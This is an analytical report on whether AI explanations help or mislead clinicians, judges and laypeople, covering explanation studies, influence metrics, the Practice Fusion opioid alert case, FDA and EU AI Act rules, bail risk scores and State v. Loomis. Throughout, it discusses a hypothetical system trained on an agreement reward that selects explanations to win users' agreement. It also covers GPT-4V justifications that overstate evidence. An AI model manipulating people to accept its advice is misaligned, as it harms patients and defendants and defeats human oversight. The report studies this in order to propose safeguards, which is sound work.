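The 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs and judged whether each showed a mole (nevus) or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. An image model classified ten of the photographs correctly and two incorrectly. Each group saw the model's predictions with either a confidence figure alone, a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V. The table shows how much their accuracy changed.

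| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Displays that helped people more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging it. The extra harm from written explanations, compared with the prediction alone, was statistically significant (*p* = .035).

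Written explanations still had the best overall result, a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same with a less accurate AI, written explanations would give worse results than the prediction alone once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. A hospital that tested an explanation only with an accurate model could easily miss this.

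The similar images all had the same label as the prediction. When the model mistook a mole for melanoma, people saw only real melanomas that resembled it, even if a harmless mole resembled it more. Showing the most similar images regardless of label would have given people stronger evidence.

The written explanations had a similar weakness, because GPT-4V wrote them to justify another model's predictions. Xu and colleagues found that it rarely invented features and more often applied the official warning signs of melanoma to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. Its explanation for one wrong prediction was that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which can also be true of an unusual but harmless mole. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

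When the AI was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they were right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the explanations often made people surer of their wrong answers. This added confidence could matter more than the wrong answer if someone who is sure that a melanoma is harmless doesn't see a doctor.

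The 153 physicians had the much harder task of naming the condition in each photograph without a list of answers, and were right only 11.5% of the time on their own. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction alone raised it most, by 25.8 points, and written explanations raised it least, by 17.7, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

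Written explanations helped physicians judge whether their own answers were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI, which is close to zero, and 0.49 with written explanations. The benefit held even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other explanations weakened the correlation. A physician who knows she may be wrong can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. This improvement is the best result for explanations in any of these medical studies, but the published *p*-value implies that the 0.49 correlation comes from only about 26 physicians.

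Xu and colleagues also claim that physicians resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice without lowering her score. Jabbour's participants started at 73%, so their accuracy had much more room to fall, and it fell substantially.

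To check whether expertise made the difference, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But this measure is also unreliable on such a hard task. If the AI was wrong about two photographs, a physician who ignored it and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of getting both wrong too, so she would probably count as deferential. Expertise may well protect people, but measuring how much would require an easier task.

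Some participants made a decision before seeing the AI's prediction, as users of Ardent do, while others saw the prediction first. Final accuracy was about the same, but among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the prediction first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved diagnosis and late ones made little difference. The two findings are compatible, because following early advice more readily helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong.

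### Measuring influence beyond agreement

Measures of accuracy and agreement can both fail to reveal bad influence, as accuracy may have done with Xu and colleagues' physicians. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) proposes more informative measures and applies them to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. The studies covered MRI scans, X-rays, heart tracings (ECGs) and a fourth set labelled ENDO.

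Campagner and colleagues define influence as a system's capacity to change a person's mind, or their confidence in a decision, through its output. They distinguish this from persuasion, which aims to get someone to adopt a particular view. Designing for appropriate influence means helping the person and the AI reach better decisions together, even when the person disagrees with the AI. By this definition, a layer trained on an agreement reward is built to persuade.

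Their measures compare the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision with the right answer. Two of them use the four outcomes of a disagreement described in the first section:

automation bias = odds of overreliance / odds of a sound rejection

self-anchoring bias = odds of underreliance / odds of a corrected mistake

The odds of an outcome are the number of cases where it happened divided by the number where it didn't. A ratio above 1 means the harmful outcome was more common than the beneficial one.

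Each of the two layers described earlier handled 100 disagreements, with the model right in 70. The layer that persuaded the clinician every time produced 30 cases of overreliance and no sound rejections, so its automation bias is infinite. The selective layer produced 5 cases of overreliance and 25 sound rejections, so its automation bias is (5/95) / (25/75), or about 0.16. The first layer scores higher on agreement, but its automation bias shows that something is wrong with it.

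In the four medical studies, agreement between clinicians and AI reached 81%, but this does not necessarily show strong influence, because they may agree often when both recognise the easy cases. For MRI scans, the odds of clinicians wrongly keeping their own reading were nearly seven times the odds of the AI correcting them (a self-anchoring bias of 6.94). X-ray decisions had the highest score on the researchers' overall influence index, 0.27.

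A designer who saw the MRI figure might reasonably want to make the system more convincing. Measuring automation bias would show whether this also led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. A hospital could calculate both figures for each type of explanation if clinicians recorded a decision before seeing the advice and someone later established the right answer. It would also need enough cases in which the AI was wrong, which could take a long time to collect if the AI was accurate.

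### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

The researchers in these studies had no financial interest in what clinicians decided, but a company that supplies decision-support software might. In January 2020, Practice Fusion, a San Francisco electronic health records company, agreed to pay $145 million to resolve US criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid maker in return for using its software to influence doctors' prescriptions.

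Practice Fusion asked the opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert, which it promoted as a good return on investment because it would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. MedCity News, citing court documents, reports that the system generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019.

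In the civil case, the government alleged that under thirteen other arrangements with drug companies, Practice Fusion let the companies help choose the medical guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for showing them, and in some cases write the wording. It also alleged that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion settled these claims without any finding that it was liable.

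This was rule-based software that showed the alert when a patient's record met criteria people had chosen. No algorithm learned which message would change a doctor's mind. But the commercial aim was close to an agreement reward, because each extra prescription counted as a success whether or not the patient needed the drug.

Suppose a doctor could have clicked on the alert for an explanation. A faithful explanation would have listed the facts that triggered the alert, perhaps that the patient had reported pain at several visits and had no treatment plan, and it might have named the guideline behind the rule. The doctor could have checked these facts against the patient's record. If she knew the guideline well, she might also have noticed that the criteria were too broad or that the alert left out a safer treatment. The explanation could then have protected her patients when an alert departed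 from medical standards.

But she would not have learned from the explanation that a marketing department had paid for the alert. The software didn't use the payment to decide when to show the alert, so a complete and faithful account of how the rule worked could leave it out. Feature attribution has the same limit, because it scores the patient's details, which don't include the sponsor. Likewise, a clinician can't learn from an explanation of a model's recommendation how the developers trained the layer that selected the explanation.

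The sponsorship still affects how much the alert should count as evidence. A doctor has good reason to trust criteria chosen by independent specialists more than the same criteria chosen by a company that profits from the prescription. If she doesn't know who chose them, she can't work out what she should believe, however carefully she reads the explanation.

Prosecutors addressed the purpose of the alerts directly, through an agreement that required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored decision support before Practice Fusion could use it. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct on a website. It isn't clear from the case how much the alerts changed medical care. The Department of Justice says that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after receiving the alerts, but they would have written some of those anyway.

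### The American rule on independent review

Practice Fusion's alerts were a type of software that American law partly exempts from medical device regulation. The exemption dates from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 and depends on whether clinicians can check the software's reasons. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the software must work with medical information and support a healthcare professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. It must also be meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, which would rule out the image models in the studies above.

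The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption on January 6, 2026. It did so without asking for public comment, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to promote innovation in AI, although the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. Another version replaced it on January 29, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document by the consultancy Innolitics. The statute requires independent review, so the agency can interpret that requirement but can't remove it.

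To meet the requirement, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, it should also describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. In the January 6 revision, the FDA treats urgency as a reason to doubt that independent review is possible. But it still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

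These conditions address part of the problem. A clinician with thirty seconds to decide can't examine five explanations, so stricter regulation of urgent software makes sense. The exemption also covers only software for professionals, and Xu and colleagues' results support that limit. Written explanations clearly misled the public, while physicians at least became better at judging when they were right.

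Still, a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation may not notice when the recommendation is bad. Jabbour's participants had the patient's history, the X-ray and a heat map that exposed the model's bias, yet their accuracy fell by nine percentage points. The statute's test is what the software is meant to enable, and it sets no minimum for how often clinicians must reject wrong advice in practice.

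The requirement also doesn't directly address selection. A layer like Ardent that worked with blood results instead of images could show a clinician genuine reasons but arrange them to win her agreement. A plain-language account of how the developers built the algorithm might mention the agreement reward, but the recommended items don't specifically include it, and a developer might describe only the model that makes the recommendations.

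A regulator might be able to challenge such a layer because the statute focuses on purpose. The exemption requires that developers not intend clinicians to rely primarily on the software's recommendations, and the regulator could argue that rewarding the software every time a clinician accepts one is evidence that the developer does intend this. The developer could reply that the layer is meant to persuade clinicians with reasons they can check. The wording of the requirement doesn't settle who is right.

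Practice Fusion's alerts could probably have displayed accurate reasons and still concealed their sponsor. Prosecutors could act because the company had taken kickbacks, which are illegal whatever explanation an alert displays. The kickback law would not apply to a vendor that trained its software to win agreement but took no payment from anyone who profited from the prescriptions.

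## Do explanations protect decisions in criminal justice?

American courts have long used decision-support software. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. A typical tool estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and a judge considers the estimate when deciding on bail or a sentence.

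The record of these tools in court can't show whether explanations protect judges from bad advice, because the tools mostly gave a score or a recommendation without explaining the result for a particular defendant. They also weren't trained to persuade judges. Their record is still evidence of how judges respond to advice, and of how hard it would be to notice if a more persuasive system misled them.

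### Mistakes that nobody sees

Suppose a judge plans to release a defendant, but the software rates him as high risk and she keeps him in jail. If he would have come to court and committed no crime, she made a mistake that nobody will find out about, whereas the mistake would be obvious if she released him and he robbed someone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

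No test can show what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A court could therefore count how often its judges followed advice to detain people, but not how often that advice was wrong. A correctness reward could likewise score only the cases where the judge released someone. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since needless antibiotics can also go unnoticed, but a laboratory can often test for bacteria afterwards.

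The right decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, measure the quality of bail decisions by adding up two kinds of error:

cost = share wrongly released + *ℓ* × share needlessly restricted

Here *ℓ* is how bad a needless restriction is compared with a wrong release, so a judge should restrict a defendant when his risk is above *ℓ*/(1 + *ℓ*). If she thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If she thinks a needless restriction is only a quarter as bad, it is 20%. Two judges who agree that a defendant's risk is 30% could therefore reach opposite decisions without either misreading the evidence.

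A judge weighs one person's liberty against other people's safety, whereas a doctor mostly weighs good and bad effects on the same patient. A system could change the judge's decision just by making her more afraid of wrongly releasing someone. Comparing her belief with the warranted one would not reveal this.

In both medicine and criminal justice, the software influences a professional whose decision affects someone else. But a patient can usually refuse treatment or ask for a second opinion, and the doctor is supposed to act in the patient's interest. A defendant can't refuse a sentence, and if software misleads the judge, the defendant has to discover this and prove it, possibly from jail.

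### Sentencing by risk score

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia courts adopted a risk score for sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response but often departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

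In the 2019 version, Stevenson and Doleac reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In a talk with the same title, Doleac (2019) said that scoring just above the cutoff for "low risk" raised a defendant's chance of incarceration by 6 to 7 percentage points. The published estimate may differ.

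People just above a cutoff are nearly identical to people just below it, so a slightly higher score should hardly change what a judge believes about them. A jump of 6 or 7 points suggests that judges responded to the label more than to the underlying risk. They may have had a legitimate reason, because the label also determined the official recommendation, which a judge might follow even in a borderline case.

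### Recommendations as protection from blame

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Kentucky's software added up points for answers to a checklist, with 0 to 5 meaning low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges could already see the risk level when, in June 2011, a new policy recommended that they not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The software calculated risk the same way before and after the policy.

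Decisions without money bail then rose by 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk cases, where the recommendation didn't change. The predictions could have caused part of that rise, because the policy also required judges to consider risk levels that some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the cases where they weren't, the recommendation alone increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% among defendants close to the high-risk threshold.

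A second check used people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges needed little help from software to recognise them as low risk, yet the rate of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. If a judge releases someone on the software's advice and that person commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the policy. Consistent with this, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

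This kind of influence is a problem for the proposal to let software argue only through explanations. An explanation can correct a judge who has misjudged the risk, but it gives her little help if she is following the advice to protect herself. It might even make the advice safer for her to follow, because she could cite the stated reasons later. Software trained with a reward for agreement would receive the same reward for convincing a judge as for giving her an excuse.

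Judges also follow recommendations that are wrong. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler form of advice. Officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence, and these affected the sentences judges gave. Anyone could have found such a mistake by redoing the calculation, so being able to check advice doesn't ensure that anyone does.

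### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best evidence on whether a risk score improves decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a defendant's age and roughly eight facts about his criminal history to estimate the risk that he will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases him without a deposit.

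Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases. The software calculated a recommendation in every case, whether or not the judge saw it, so their published counts show how much seeing it affected the judge's decision.

| | Judge didn't see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
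| Matched when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 85.1% | 88.6% |

The selective labels problem made it harder to tell whether decisions improved. If a defendant got cash bail, nobody could observe how he would have behaved on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solved this by comparing the two randomly assigned groups. In each group:

needless cash bail = all who would behave on a signature bond − those who got one and behaved

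The first quantity on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups on average, so subtracting one group's result from the other's cancels it. Suppose that, out of every 100 defendants, 60 got a signature bond and behaved when the judge had no PSA, and 63 did when the judge had one. Then the PSA led to three fewer people getting needless cash bail, though the number who still got it needlessly is unknown.

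The trial found no significant improvement in any of the three outcomes. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points and left the error rate about the same. A reward based on agreement would still have increased. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, because it would have put many more people on cash bail needlessly.

The researchers present these interim data as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final result. An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. Imai and colleagues add that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes very harmful, which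 is a judgment about *ℓ*, not about accuracy.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky is a partial exception, at least for defendants near the threshold. Judges' apparent resistance is only partly reassuring, because nobody designed these tools to overcome it.

### Laboratory evidence

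Experiments can avoid some of these difficulties by using records of people whom courts released, because the outcomes are known. In an early example from 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk assessment. Participants did worse than the assessment alone, even though they could see its predictions, and they couldn't reliably judge its accuracy or their own. Using it also led them to give higher risk estimates for black defendants and lower ones for white defendants.

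Later experiments added explanations to predictions about reoffending. Neither Li and Yin's results nor those of Yang and colleagues give any reason to expect users to notice when someone has altered an explanation.

The participants in these studies are laypeople who don't risk losing an election over a wrong answer, so the studies can't test the protection from blame that seemed to matter in Kentucky. They also leave out defendants whom courts refused to release, who may be the hardest to judge. *Man and Machine* finds substantial gaps in what researchers know about how judges respond to AI advice and how much judges differ from one another.

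### State v. Loomis

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case, the defendant challenged a score that nobody in the courtroom could fully explain. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in it but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent.

A report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included his results from COMPAS, a risk assessment made by the company Northpointe. Bar charts showed him as high risk on all three scales: pretrial misconduct, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The report also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence, and the judge listed them among his reasons for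 ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history. Loomis's two sentences totaled eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process in three ways. He couldn't check the score's accuracy, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and wouldn't disclose how it weighted each factor. The score was based on groups of offenders, but he was entitled to an individual sentence. It also took his gender into account.

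The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it said that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, which recorded, for example, that he had 12 previous arrests. He could also argue that other information showed the scores were wrong, and he had the same copy of the assessment as the judge. On individual sentencing, it held that a group-based score was acceptable as one factor among several. On gender, it found that including gender made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on it.

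The court's first answer is only partly convincing. Loomis could correct a wrong number of arrests, but he couldn't find out whether the correction would change his score. His expert witness testified that the sentencing court didn't know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Northpointe was the only party that knew exactly how the score worked. According to a concurring opinion in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the court refused to let Northpointe file a brief, over the dissent of the justice who wrote that opinion.

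The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores has to list these limits and give five cautions:

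- Northpointe has kept secret how it weights the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

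The sentence stood because the judge later said that he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. The Supreme Court concluded that he had given the scores little or no weight. He may have been right, given Loomis's record. But judges can't easily tell what influenced them, and an appeal court that relies on their recollection will seldom find that a score made a difference.

### A general caution compared with an explanation

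Because Wisconsin's cautions are the same for every defendant, they may lead a judge to give all scores less weight, but they can't help her tell a good score from a bad one.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a judge and a risk score disagree, and the score is right in 60. Without any warning, she follows the score half the time, whether it is right or wrong, and makes 50 correct decisions. If a warning cuts that to a quarter of the time, she avoids ten more of the score's errors but rejects fifteen more of its correct ratings, and makes 45 correct decisions. If an explanation of each score instead leads her to follow it in 60% of the cases where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong, she makes 64 correct decisions.

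The opinion contains a good example of what a judge might learn from such an explanation. According to Wisconsin's Department of Corrections, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. A judge who knew that these facts had produced a defendant's score could decide how much they should count. If she were told only that scores describe groups, she would not know that this defendant's score was misleading.

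Real judges may not use explanations this well, since heat maps that exposed a biased model did little to help the clinicians in Jabbour's study. Cautions also contain information that no explanation of a single score could provide. An accurate list of the factors behind Loomis's rating would not have revealed that nobody had validated COMPAS in Wisconsin. A court needs both explanations and cautions. If a layer like Ardent chose the explanations, the court would also need a caution about how that layer was trained.

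### European duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act goes further than Wisconsin's written warning. The high-risk uses listed in its Annex III include law enforcement and the administration of justice, so the list would probably cover a European court's use of a reoffending score. Three articles are relevant besides Article 5, which bans manipulative techniques.

| Article | Who benefits | What it requires |
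|---|---|---|
| 13 | The organisation using the system | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it properly, with instructions covering the system's accuracy and limits |
| 14 | The people overseeing it | A design that lets them understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output and override it |
| 86 | The person affected by a decision | On request, a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

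Article 14 describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and specifically mentions systems that make recommendations. Of the three, it comes closest to addressing overreliance. But a judge can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it, especially if following the advice protects her from blame. Rewarding a system during training for winning her agreement would work against the article's purpose, although the article doesn't explicitly prohibit it.

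The European Union postponed many of these duties in July 2026 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The Annex III date was originally August 2, 2026.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 14. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a later chapter, and may already apply, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general starting date hasn't changed for provisions without a date of their own. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so a defendant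 who asked for an explanation before December 2027 might be told to wait.

Article 86 might not have helped Loomis much even if it had applied to his case. The court could truthfully have told him that it had reached its conclusions on other grounds and that the score supported them. That would have described the system's role without revealing how Northpointe calculated the score.

### Who can contest a decision?

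Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, asked 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States what they wanted from automated decisions. Many saw explanations as a way to find wrong data and challenge the result. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American participant said. Another expected not to understand an explanation and preferred the more accurate system, as long as they could still appeal and discuss the score with someone. The workshops used hypothetical scenarios, and the participants weren't facing a criminal charge.

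How people can use an explanation depends on what else they know. A defendant is the best person to notice that his record lists an arrest that never happened, but he is poorly placed to tell whether a model gives arrests too much weight, because that requires data on many defendants and someone who can analyse them. A judge can decide that a factor is irrelevant to the purpose of a sentence, but she may not know that the information about it is false. An explanation written only for the judge would therefore leave out the defendant, who is the most likely to spot a factual error.

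Courts have an advantage over hospitals in that a defence lawyer has a strong reason to look for the evidence a persuasive system leaves out. If such a system showed the judge the one explanation most likely to make her agree, the lawyer could open the other four and argue from them. To do this, the lawyer would need to know which explanations the judge saw, in what order, and what the system was trained to achieve. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on the fact that Loomis and his judge had the same document. If a layer adapted its explanations to each judge, the defence would not see what the judge saw unless the court disclosed the layer's logs. Disclosure would help less at a bail hearing, where the judge often decides within minutes and the lawyer has hardly any time to read the logs.

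## What else could limit manipulation?

A defence lawyer has a reason to look for what a persuasive system leaves out, but in a hospital usually nobody has the job of challenging the software. Restricting the system to explanations limits what it can show but doesn't give anyone that job. The training may still reward the wrong thing, and the clinician may see only one side, be unable to check it, or have no time to try. Researchers have proposed safeguards for each of these problems.

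| What goes wrong | Possible safeguard | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards agreement with wrong advice | Reward right decisions, or penalise harmful influence | Someone has to find out what the right answer was |
| The person sees only the case for the recommendation | Show evidence for and against every option, or let two AIs debate | More to read, and people may follow good advice less often |
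| The person can't check the explanation | Calculate the recommendation from arguments people can inspect and change | Someone has to check the arguments |
| The person goes along with the advice to save effort | Ask for a first judgement, force a pause, or pay for independent work | Time, money and new ways to game the system |

### Changing the reward

In a helpful switch, the clinician gives up a wrong decision for right advice. In a harmful switch, she gives up a right decision for wrong advice. The obvious remedy for an agreement reward is to count the two separately. With *c* again standing for the share of disagreements in which the model is right, and *s* and *w* for how often she switches when it is right and when it is wrong, the reward could be:

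reward = *c·s* − *k*·(1 − *c*)·*w*

Here *k* is the number of helpful switches needed to make up for one harmful switch. Setting *k* to 1 ranks systems in the same order as rewarding correct final decisions. In the earlier example of 100 disagreements, the layer that always persuades the clinician (70 helpful switches and 30 harmful ones) scores 40 when *k* is 1 and −20 when *k* is 3. The selective layer (60 helpful and 5 harmful) scores 55 when *k* is 1 and 45 when *k* is 3.

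This works only if the layer can distinguish good advice from bad. Suppose an explanation makes the clinician 10 percentage points more likely to switch, whether the model is right or wrong. If the model is right in 70 of 100 cases, showing the explanation adds seven helpful switches and three harmful ones. A correctness reward would therefore favour the explanation, as would any *k* below about 2.3. When the model is usually right, a layer trained on correct decisions may push advice as indiscriminately as one trained on agreement. To do better, the layer needs information about when the model fails, such as the model's record on similar patients.

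Raising *k* would make the layer more cautious. But a layer that never persuades anyone scores zero, and if *k* is high enough, zero is the best possible score. The clinician would then get no help correcting her own mistakes.

Neither reward addresses a system that changes what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes penalising such changes. The method learns from data how recommendations change people's preferences, then uses this to predict, before a new system is deployed, how that system would change them. The designers define which shifts they consider safe, for example by comparing users' preferences with their initial ones or with those they would have developed under random recommendations. Training then penalises the system for moving preferences away from these benchmarks.

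In simulations, penalised systems stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than unpenalised ones. The estimates also ranked systems in the same order as the simulated users' true preferences did. With real people, the estimates can't be checked against true preferences. The method also needs a model of how preferences lead to choices, and that model could be wrong.

In the antibiotics case, the relevant preference is how much worse the clinician considers a missed infection than an unnecessary prescription. Suppose she used to prescribe when she thought the chance of bacterial infection was above 40%, but after six months with the layer her threshold is 20%. A penalty could count this change against the layer even if she judged every patient's risk correctly. But she might have lowered her threshold for a good reason, such as a dangerous local outbreak, so someone has to decide which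 changes are acceptable. The penalty also does nothing about false beliefs, and would have to accompany a reward for correct decisions.

All of this is harder when the right answer arrives late or never. A hospital could wait for laboratory results before updating the layer, or train it on old cases with settled diagnoses. It could also follow up a random sample of patients. If it heard only from patients who came back sicker, the layer would learn that sending people home is nearly always a mistake. When the answer never arrives for one of the two decisions, as with jailed defendants, it seems safer to set the explanations in advance than to let software learn which ones persuade.

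### Evidence for and against each option

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that help people understand the AI and those that make them weigh the evidence for themselves. Explanations of a recommendation belong to the first group. The best-developed proposal in the second is evaluative AI, from Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*

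Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what he thinks is the right decision and defends it, however unsure he is. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they preferred, and three chose Bluster. Most explainable AI nevertheless resembles Bluster, because it gives reasons for its own recommendation and against the alternatives. Miller calls this persuasive even when nobody trained the system to persuade.

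An evaluative system may narrow the options, and then it provides evidence for and against whichever one the person wants to consider. It doesn't have to recommend any of them. Miller's prototype for skin lesions cuts seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetry and itchiness count against it.

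Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists is part of the motivation. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A layer rewarded for agreement gets no reward for supplying that evidence once the clinician has accepted its advice.

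Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 laypeople, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The evidence consisted of six features, such as location and age, each with a weight:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the option is true / probability if it is false)

A weight supports the option if it is positive and counts against it if it is negative. This is the same kind of ratio that a clinician needs to update her beliefs correctly, but here software calculates it from sales records.

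One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, also without a prediction. The researchers picked 12 houses so that the AI was wrong about six.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence only, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
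| Matched the AI when it was right | 82.2% | 58.8% | 75.6% |
| Matched the AI when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score measures whether people were confident when right and unsure when wrong. Showing evidence on all three prices produced a significantly better score than either alternative and took no longer, about 18 minutes. People who saw a prediction matched it only 8 points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, while with evidence on every option the gap was 22 points. Hiding the prediction and showing only its evidence gave the smallest gap, apparently because participants couldn't tell what the evidence was for and relied on their own knowledge of houses.

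In two of the groups nobody saw the AI's answer, so a match there shows only that people reached the same conclusion as the AI. The AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. If the rates in the table held for a better AI, showing its predictions would reduce the total of the two kinds of error once it was right more than about 76% of the time. A hospital that withheld a very accurate model's recommendations would therefore have to believe that following bad advice does more harm than missing good advice.

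Showing both sides doesn't help when the evidence points the wrong way. For one house, every feature supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants chose medium, but the right answer was high. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence, although nobody intended to deceive. A system that could choose which features to show might produce such cases on purpose, so a two-sided display needs a fixed rule for what goes on it, which Le and colleagues' formula provides.

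Clinicians seem to like the general idea. The 2025 study *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* looked at AI support for medical emergencies, and twelve participants ignored the AI's recommendations. One surgeon wanted to know how its developers had trained it and whose recommendations it was using. Participants worried less about an AI that only pulled together patient information. A surgical resident said that if the AI made recommendations, a junior doctor might be "more afraid to go against what the AI says".

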